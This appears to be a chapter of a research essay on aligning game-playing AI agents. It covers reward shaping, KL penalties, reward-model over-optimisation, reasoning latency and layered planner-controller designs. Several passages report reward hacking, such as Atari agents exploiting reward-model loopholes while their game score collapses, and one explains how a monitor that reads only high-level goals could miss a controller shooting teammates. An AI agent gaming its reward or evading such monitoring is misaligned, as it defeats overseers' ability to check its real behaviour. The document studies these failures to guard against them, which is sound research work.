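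Engine variables can also speed up learning without changing the goal, through potential-based shaping. The developer picks a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that measures how promising a state is, and adds to each step's reward

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

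If the developer sets the potential to zero at the end of every run, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's actions cannot affect that term, so the shaping does not change which policy is best. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the next objective and $\gamma$ is 1. Moving five metres closer adds five points and moving five metres away subtracts five, so running back and forth gains nothing. A bonus given only for moving closer would reward running back and forth.

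The same guarantee makes shaping useless for adding a preference. If the potential measures how good a companion the agent seems at each moment, the farmer may learn faster or slower, but farming remains the best policy. Shaping works better with human preference as the goal and progress in the game as the potential. The guarantee covers only the best possible policy, so shaping may still change the habits of an agent with limited training.

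The rewards in *Player-1* and the Playhouse are also differences between successive values, but they don't reset the last value to zero. A run that ends with a higher score earns more, so these rewards do define the goal.

### Protecting skills the agent has not used yet

The Minecraft agent pretrained on internet video shows what a reward from the game engine can add to imitation. Baker and colleagues rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, with ten minutes per episode. The reward for most items was capped. The agent earned a twentieth of a point for each plank, up to twenty planks, one point for a crafting table, and four for an iron pickaxe. Training took about 1.4 million episodes, which a person would need 27 years to watch without a break, so only a program could have scored them all.

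The reward was still misleading in places. For example, the agent could collect stone fastest by digging down immediately and leaving the crafting table behind, but it then needed a table to make a stone pickaxe.

The team added a KL penalty to keep the agent close to its pretrained policy $\pi_{\mathrm{pre}}$:

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \rho\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{pre}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The two policies appear in the opposite order from the RLHF objective. This penalty is therefore large when the tuned policy stops doing things the pretrained policy did, whereas the usual RLHF penalty is large when the tuned policy does things the reference rarely did. The pretrained agent had learned from players who smelted iron, but it could use that skill only after many earlier steps, and without the penalty it might forget the skill before ever being rewarded for it. The coefficient $\rho$ started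 at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 iterations, to roughly 0.03, so that the reward could eventually outweigh the penalty.

With the penalty, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The rates for human players with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%. Without the penalty, the agent learned to collect only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which it could already obtain before reinforcement learning.

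This is strong evidence that the penalty helped, but each method was run only once, and the run without the penalty used a lower learning rate, the best of five that the team tried. At the standard rate, the agent trained without the penalty did not even learn to collect logs. Baker and colleagues suspect that the penalty also prevents damaging early updates, so forgetting may not explain the whole difference.

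The starting policy mattered too. The successful agent had first been fine-tuned on videos of the opening minutes of a game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that players consistently make crafting tables and simple tools in those minutes. An agent that went straight from training on general play to reinforcement learning learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but never to smelt the iron. The jump-pad agents were trained without a KL penalty, but they had no sequence of later skills to preserve.

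### Moving from high scores to a human style

Baker's agent learned to imitate first and to score afterwards. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order. Its method, ALIGN-GAP, starts with an agent that already earns a high engine reward and moves it towards the style of a small set of recordings. The reward model learns from pairs of clips, one from the recordings and one from the agent. The recorded clip always counts as better, so nobody has to compare the two.

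A behaviour that the agent already shares with the recordings needs no further reward. The researchers therefore take the agent's clip $\tau$, replace its actions with those the original agent would have chosen in the same states, and call the result $\tau'$. The calibrated reward is the difference in score:

$$R_{\mathrm{cal}}(\tau) = R_\phi(\tau) - R_\phi(\tau').$$

Training then shifts gradually from the engine reward to this one:

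$$R = (1-\alpha)\,r_{\mathrm{env}} + \alpha\,R_{\mathrm{cal}},$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. The gradual change matters because an agent whose reward changes suddenly can lose skills it already had. On one simulated running task, an abrupt switch to the reward model left the agent with a return of about zero, compared with 105 for the play it was meant to match. ALIGN-GAP came within one point.

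ALIGN-GAP came closest to the target style in ten of twelve combinations of task and style, in a comparison that included versions of it with parts removed. The version without calibration did best in the other two. But the "humans" in these tests were other trained agents with different reward weights, and each provided ten episodes. The researchers also tested Pac-Man and Space Invaders, where an algorithm sorted recordings into three styles for each game. The results show that a few recordings can be enough to move an agent towards a recognisable style, but not that people would enjoy playing with it.

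Ending with $\alpha=1$ also means that the engine reward no longer protects the agent's ability. In one running style, moving forward earned nothing, and the agent to be imitated scored only 2 on the original reward, compared with 103 for the high-scoring agent. ALIGN-GAP matched the low score almost exactly, as intended. A studio that wanted its companion to stay competent would have to stop at a smaller $\alpha$, which would mean choosing a weight again.

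In *Towards Building Human-like Smart Agents in Modern 3D Video Games*, Sun, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for the shooter *PUBG Mobile* both to win and to play like a human throughout training. The agent chooses an "intention", a vector that a second network turns into a short sequence of actions. It receives a reward from the game engine and a KL penalty when its intentions move away from those that human players would probably have had in the same state. It won all 1,000 rounds against the game's built-in opponents, while an agent trained with hand-written penalties for unnatural behaviour won 95% and a cloned agent won 82%.

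Thirty experienced players and developers helped identify signs of human or unnatural play. The new agent did best on most of them. Its count for moving backwards without reason was 24, compared with 353 for the agent with hand-written penalties and 1,210 for the cloned agent. But its count for needless sprinting outside fights was the worst, at 116, compared with 13 for the cloned agent. An average over these signs would have hidden the sprinting, which a player walking beside the agent might notice first.

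### When a higher score means worse play

An agent can raise its reward while its real performance gets worse, a problem called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for text in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large reward model instead of human judges to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then trained language models against the smaller reward models.

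Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned policy and the one it started from. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. The score rises, peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and then falls. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.4, it would peak at a KL divergence of about 20 and return to its starting level at about 148. The smaller model's own score keeps rising well past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score would not notice the decline.

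Larger reward models and more comparisons generally reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. The jump-pad reward model worked with 100, but it only had to learn a simple rule from perfect labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods also over-optimise, that the same formula fits them, and that correcting for reply length did not cure the problem.

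Ibarz and colleagues found the same kind of decline in games. They froze reward models from successful training runs on nine Atari games and used them to train new agents. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents found loopholes that dramatically raised their predicted reward while the game score collapsed. The loopholes did not last when people or a program kept labelling new clips during training, because the reward model could learn that the new behaviour was bad.

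The human judges seemed to favour clips in which the agent was exploring in a particular direction, probably to encourage that exploration. But the reward learned from their labels trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

More recently, Laidlaw and colleagues explained why a reward can look sound before training and fail afterwards. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true goal in the situations that a base policy reaches. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true result worse than the base policy's. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. The definition covers engine rewards as well as learned ones. Kills may correlate with good teamwork in recorded matches but stop doing so once an agent learns to farm them.

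The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured is therefore likely to appear in game agents too, but the location of the peak can't be predicted from the text curves. Even for text, they found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than picking the best of many samples, and they warn against using KL to compare methods. In a game, KL also depends on the number of controls and on how many key patterns produce the same movement. Chat training normally draws on the same prompts throughout, whereas a game agent can move into places the reward model has never scored, so its decline may be more sudden. A loophole that earns a little reward every second can also earn more in a longer match.

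Game studios have a better way than chat developers to measure how true performance changes as an agent trains against a reward model. They can pick an engine variable such as the score, hide it from the agent, train a reward model on comparisons that a program derives from it, and plot its true value during training. The result would apply only to that game and variable, and a reward model that judges whether an agent is good company might fail earlier.

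### One door and three thousand key presses

In Gao's experiments, a KL penalty, the usual defence against over-optimisation, worked much like stopping training early. At the same distance from the starting policy, the large model's score was about the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings. They also note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while increasing KL only slightly, and that other changes increase KL without affecting the reward.

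This mismatch can be severe in games. Suppose a door near the start of a five-minute match leads to the place where enemies reappear. The base agent goes through it in 1% of matches, and tuning raises this to 99%. If the agent still acts as before on each side of the door, the change adds only about 4.5 to the KL divergence for the whole match, or 0.0015 for each of 3,000 actions. If another agent instead taps its keys in a slightly different rhythm that no player would notice, this could add 0.01 at every step, for a total of 30. The penalty for this harmless change is nearly seven times as large as the penalty for farming the enemies.

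A limit on the total KL for a match restricts how much more likely any event can become. But even a limit of 0.5 would let the agent go through the door in about 22% of matches, and it would leave almost no room for useful changes. The limit also doesn't depend on how much harm the agent does after going through.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing where the policies go as well as what they do. A policy's occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less. They penalise the chi-squared divergence between the tuned policy and the base policy,

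$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{base}}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\mathrm{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\mathrm{base}}(s,a)}.$$

If the base agent spends 1% of its time in the area behind the door and the tuned agent spends 99%, this divergence is about 97. The researchers prove that a large enough penalty on the divergence gives a lower bound on the improvement in the true goal, and that a proxy more strongly correlated with that goal needs a smaller penalty. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in RLHF for chat, the method did better on the true goal than penalties on actions alone.

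When a chat reply is treated as a single action, the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives, so comparing states adds nothing. Comparing states may matter a great deal for a game agent, but it is harder to do because a network has to estimate the divergence from samples of play, and two screenshots of the same room may look quite different.

A penalty on new states would also have hindered the Minecraft agent, which had to go deep underground for diamonds that its pretrained policy never found. An unfamiliar place can be a loophole or the next stage of the game, depending on what the designer wants. A studio can at least log where each agent spends its time. If the tuned companion suddenly starts spending most of its time behind one door, someone can watch a few matches before training continues.

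## Reasoning before acting when the game does not wait

Premise 7 is that the model has time to reason before it acts, which several alignment methods for chat now depend on. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced for its reasoning models, developers train a model to recall the relevant parts of a written policy and work out how they apply before it answers. Developers can also read the reasoning, or have a second model read it, and hold back the answer if they find a problem.

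Both methods need time to write the reasoning, and checking it takes more. They need the relevant facts in a form the model can put into words. The reasoning also has to influence what the model does next. Otherwise, the model can state the policy correctly and then ignore it, and a reader learns little about the action from the reasoning.

### The price of a thousand tokens

If a model writes $n$ tokens of reasoning at $v$ tokens a second, and the game expects $f$ actions a second, the number of actions that fall due in the meantime is

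$$N = \frac{f\,n}{v}.$$

An agent that takes ten actions a second has 100 milliseconds for each one. At 100 tokens a second, a model can generate ten tokens in that time, barely enough to name the keys. Reasoning for a thousand tokens would take ten seconds, or 100 actions, which is about as long as a whole run to a jump pad. Fitting that reasoning into a single action would require 10,000 tokens a second.

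The action is also out of date when it arrives, because the model chose it for a screenshot that is now ten seconds old. If something important changes at random once every five seconds on average, the chance that nothing has changed after $L$ seconds is $e^{-L/5}$, which is 97% after 0.15 seconds, 22% after 7.5 seconds and less than 4% after 17 seconds. More careful reasoning improves the choice for the scene in the screenshot, but it takes longer, so the game is less likely to still match that scene.

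### Stopping the clock

The best evidence on delay comes from running the same game at different speeds. For *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small visual games with adjustable clocks. In one, the agent enters a code by clicking keys on a rotating keyboard. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9.0% of the games at normal speed. It passed 57.0% when they ran 64 times slower, where ten seconds of thinking use up 0.16 seconds of the game, and 75.0% when each game froze until the agent acted. The tasks were otherwise the same, so most of the failures at normal speed came from lack of time.

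Extra reasoning helped Astra mainly when it did not have to react quickly. Aggarwal and Welleck also made versions of the games without this time pressure. On these, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to very high increased its pass rate from 58.0% to 66.0%. On the originals, the rate rose from 8.0% to 9.0%, a difference of one game.

Delay hurts some tasks much more than others. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a browser engine to recreate 103 tasks based on missions from *Grand Theft Auto V*. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 62.1% of them when the simulation paused while it reasoned and 39.8% when the simulation kept running. Without the pause, the model still completed every task on foot or indoors, where a character can usually stand still between decisions. Its success rate fell from 83% to zero for following a target, from 15% to zero for intercepting one, and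 from 19% to zero for evading the police.

Those three categories account for about ten of the 23 lost tasks. The other losses must have come from driving and water tasks, because the model had never succeeded at flying and its remaining results held steady. The controls were part of the problem. A human driver keeps a foot on the accelerator while thinking about a turn, but the agent could hold a key for at most one second, after which its car received no input until the next decision.

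When the simulation paused for each decision, limiting each key press to half a second raised success to 66.3%, because the agent could look at the screen more often. The limit also nearly doubled the number of decisions per task, from about 63 to 121. In a game that does not pause, it would nearly double the number of delays too.

In *GameWorld*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of the model Qwen3-VL on 170 tasks in browser games that kept running while the model reasoned. The larger one took 6.2 to 6.4 seconds per step, depending on how it issued its actions, and completed about 17% of the tasks. The smaller one took 2.4 to 3.4 seconds and completed 15.6%. Both scored slightly lower, at 12% to 14%, when the games paused during the reasoning. This difference does not show that delay helps, because each task allowed 100 actions and a game that keeps running gives the agent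 more playing time for them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two sets of scores.

The same researchers found that the model took longer to act when it was given more of the game's history. When the larger model controlled the mouse and keyboard directly, adding the two previous rounds of play to its input increased the time per step from 7.2 to 12.8 seconds. Its average progress fell slightly, from 30.3% to 28.7%. An agent that needs to remember hearing footsteps in a room may therefore have to react more slowly when someone comes out.

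*LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) is a benchmark of 36 tasks in the team battle game *League of Legends*, where opponents keep acting while the agent reasons. Each task lasts 5 to 20 minutes, and two experienced players showed that people can complete all of them. The delays in the table include network time as well as reasoning time.

| Model and reasoning effort | Average delay | Responses per task | Tasks completed |
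|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 7.5 seconds | 43.9 | 25.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 8.4 seconds | 37.8 | 25.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 16.7 seconds | 27.1 | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, low | 2.8 seconds | 89.8 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, high | 4.7 seconds | 77.0 | 0.0% |

At high effort, Astra's delay doubled and it completed six tasks instead of nine. Each setting had only one run per task, so the difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek's model responded much faster than Astra but did worse, which suggests that speed helps little without skill. Of the 40 successful runs across all the models Yu tested, 38 involved gathering resources or developing the character. No agent met a requirement to kill an enemy champion or help a teammate do so.

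### Acting while the next plan is on its way

Robot policies that produce actions in chunks can reduce the problem by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. *FluentAct* (Bao, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used chunks of 16 commands for robot arms. The policy starts computing a new chunk from the latest image while the robot has eight commands left, and the new chunk then takes over.

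In a simulator, the median time from requesting a chunk to starting it was 153 milliseconds. At 20 commands a second, eight commands last 400 milliseconds. In a separate test, the new chunk arrived in time at all 21 handovers. An earlier method with a median of 553 milliseconds missed its first deadline in each of three trials. *FluentAct*'s success rate fell only from 99.1% to 98.8% as the delay grew from three steps to five.

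A new chunk may start with a jerk because it is computed from an older image. Bao and colleagues used preference training to smooth the transition. Their policy generated two possible continuations of the same movement, and a program selected the one that changed the robot's commands less abruptly. Training on these pairs reduced the average jump between chunks by 21.3%. Both continuations start from the same situation and last less than a second, so this training avoids much of the trouble with long recordings.

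Chunks work less well when other players can change the situation. With eight commands queued, the robot acts on images that are 400 to 750 milliseconds old. This matters little if a cup stays still on the table, but if a player appears just after the image was taken, an agent cannot respond until a later chunk. To cover ten seconds of reasoning, a game agent would have to queue 100 actions and carry them out without reacting to anything new. Chunks can therefore hide the delay of a fast, specialised policy, but not the delay of a model that writes several paragraphs before it acts.

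### A slow planner and a fast controller

Someone who defends the analogy can reply that reasoning and acting need not happen at the same speed. In a layered agent, a slow language model chooses a goal and a fast controller pursues it until the next goal arrives. If $c_k$ is what the language model knows when it makes its $k$th choice, then

$$g_k \sim \pi_{\mathrm{slow}}(\cdot \mid c_k), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_{\mathrm{fast}}(\cdot \mid h_t, g_k).$$

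A language model that needs ten seconds to reason could set one goal, such as "stay beside the player", for every 100 actions. The controller choosing those actions would be a goal-conditioned policy, like those that follow sentences or video clips in Minecraft. Experienced players similarly plan the next minute in words but don't put each dodge into words.

One network can also handle both reasoning and fast action. *Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, describes an agent that acts every 50 to 100 milliseconds but writes down its reasoning only at certain steps. To collect examples, the team asked people to think aloud as they played, with at least three comments a minute. Many comments were too general to guide the next action, and some players stopped playing while they talked, so the data often paired reasoning with inaction. These problems matter for any method based on reasoning.

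The team therefore looked for steps where the agent, without reasoning, failed to predict the human player's action. At each of these steps, the agent wrote a possible thought and predicted the action again. The team kept the thought only if the new prediction matched the human action. This makes the reasoning more likely to influence the action, because the agent had been wrong without it. But some predictions will match by luck, and the method checks them against what the player did, not what a policy allows, so a thought that led the agent to shoot a teammate would pass if the player had done the same.

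| Reasoning | Minecraft success | Doom score | Race time | 2048 score | Average tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 12.4 seconds | 445 | 22 |
| At every step | 45% | 7.2 | 11.3 seconds | 986 | 68 |
| At selected steps | 63% | 11.5 | 9.3 seconds | 924 | 37 |

Reasoning at every step gave the best result in *2048*, a number puzzle, and the worst in the shooter *Doom*, where the agent did best with no reasoning. *Game-TARS* attributes this to delay and to the agent sometimes wrongly concluding in its written reasoning that it had reached a goal, which made it stop too early. Occasional reasoning was the best compromise overall. The race time is a misleading measure of live speed because the web games paused while the model computed its actions.

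Some pauses could also be much longer than the average. At 100 tokens a second, the average of 37 tokens takes 0.37 seconds. But if the agent reasoned at only one step in 20, the extra 15 tokens per step would become 300 tokens at that step, or three seconds without an action. Even the version without reasoning would need 0.22 seconds to produce its 22 tokens, more than twice the length of a 100-millisecond step. A live agent would need faster hardware, shorter actions or a separate controller that keeps playing during the pauses.

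SIMA 2 also combines the two layers, since the same Gemini model reasons about the instruction and operates the controls. Once it had worked out which house the user meant by the tomato-coloured one, that conclusion held for the whole walk. This kind of reasoning suits a game well because its result stays valid for much longer than the reasoning takes to write.

Astra can write its own fast layer. When Aggarwal and Welleck let it run code, it wrote scripts that read the screen and acted between its responses. On the rotating keyboard, a script found the moving keys by matching images and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Astra's pass rate rose from 9.0% to 31.0%. A script is easier to check than a neural network because a person or a second model can read it before it runs. However, it applies a rule only if Astra has written that rule into the code.

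### The teammate and the figure at the corner

Deliberative alignment could work much as it does in chat when a language model chooses a game-playing agent's goals. For example, if the agent must not attack its teammates, the model can reason about this rule before the match and choose goals that respect it. If a player asks the agent to ambush a teammate, the model has a few seconds to consider whether the request is a joke, part of an agreed practice fight or an attempt to spoil the game. A second model can read this reasoning and hold back the new goal while the controller continues with the old one.

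Now a figure comes round a corner and is visible for half a second before it can shoot. At ten actions a second, the agent has time for five, but Astra's shortest average delay in *League of Legends* was 15 times as long as that half second. The rule is the same, but the controller has to recognise the figure and decide whether to shoot. Its goal, "defend the doorway", contains no information about who the figure is. If the controller shot every teammate who came through, someone who read only the goals would find nothing wrong with them.

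The slow layer can still influence the shot by deciding in advance how sure the controller must be. Let $p$ be the probability that the figure is an enemy, $b$ the benefit of hitting an enemy and $c$ the cost of hitting a teammate. Firing is worthwhile on average when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If hitting a teammate is nine times as bad as hitting an enemy is good, the controller should fire only when it is more than 90% sure the target is an enemy. A language model could raise this threshold when new players join, without having to judge each shot. But this relies on the controller estimating $p$ accurately. If the controller reports 95% in situations where it is right 80% of the time, one in five of the shots it fires in those situations will hit a teammate.

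A studio can also have the reasoning done before the match. A slow model could study thousands of recorded encounters and label each shot as acceptable or not, and the studio could train the controller on those labels. The controller would learn the slow model's conclusions without its written reasoning. It would then be subject again to the problems of preference training, including the limits on what the judge can see. For a rule as simple as not shooting teammates, a program that blocks such shots may be more reliable than any training.

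The slow layer can also fail by losing track of its goal. Chen and colleagues describe a run in which the model Kimi-K3 correctly read that it had to reach a rooftop. After the software shortened the model's record of the game, the model replaced this goal with a driving goal and later lost the original entirely. A rule that appears only at the start of a long match could disappear in the same way. Developers can reduce this risk by repeating the rules with every request for a new goal, which adds a little reading time but does not delay the controller's actions.

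### General models at the controls

Some game-playing agents are now chat models themselves. Astra can write a chat reply, and it can also look at a screenshot and write key presses and mouse movements for a program to carry out. In *PlayCraft*, Cheng (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol play ten browser games this way. Each response planned one second of play as 50 actions of 20 milliseconds, and the games paused while the model planned. Such a player doesn't need its own version of chat-model alignment, because whatever its developers taught it about harmful requests is already in its weights. Its controls are also text, with a probability for each token.

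The model is the same, but its situation is different. The opponent behind the wall is still hidden, a single judgement covers thousands of actions, and the game moves on while the model reasons. The model's restraint may not carry over either. A chat model learns to refuse harmful text, but whether a key press does harm depends on the scene, so the model has to connect the key with both the scene and the rule. It can do this in writing if the game pauses, but in a running game it may have to press the key without doing so.

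No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to show whether a model that learned restraint from text also shows it when pressing keys in a game. The closest results concern simpler kinds of obedience. Ouyang and colleagues counted how often models tried to use controls that the instructions ruled out, such as the mouse in a keyboard-only game. Of the eight models that controlled the mouse and keyboard directly, seven never did, and the eighth had a rate of 0.4%. These models can therefore follow a written rule about keys, but a program can check such a rule without looking at the game, and the agent gains nothing by breaking it. A harder test would be whether an agent spares a teammate who is keeping it from winning.

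Training on gameplay may also weaken a model's response to written instructions. *Game-TARS* reports that after learning from a large amount of recorded play, the agent might press the space bar to jump even when its instructions assigned jumping to another key. It also tended to keep pressing common keys, such as the one for walking forward, regardless of the situation. To fix this, the team randomly swapped the keys in the training data and described the new arrangement in the instructions, so that the agent had to read them. Developers might teach social rules similarly, with recordings of some matches where attacking a certain group is allowed and others where it is forbidden.

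In *GTAGym*, Astra completed 76% of the shooting tasks and 88% of the sniping tasks under the standard instructions. The instructions asked it to shoot the target, so this was not a lapse, but it does show that whatever Astra had learned about refusing harmful requests seldom stopped it from firing in a game. The scores measure how well the model aims, not whether it would hold its fire when it should.

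A direct test would put teammates and enemies in the agent's line of fire, with a written rule in some matches and none in others, and count the shots at teammates. Each match would be run both live and with the game paused while the agent reasons. If the agent spares its teammates only in the paused version, it has the restraint but lacks the time to apply it in live play. If it shoots them in both versions, more time would not help. The test would need many encounters, because an agent that shoots a teammate in 3% of encounters still has about a 5% chance of shooting none in 100.
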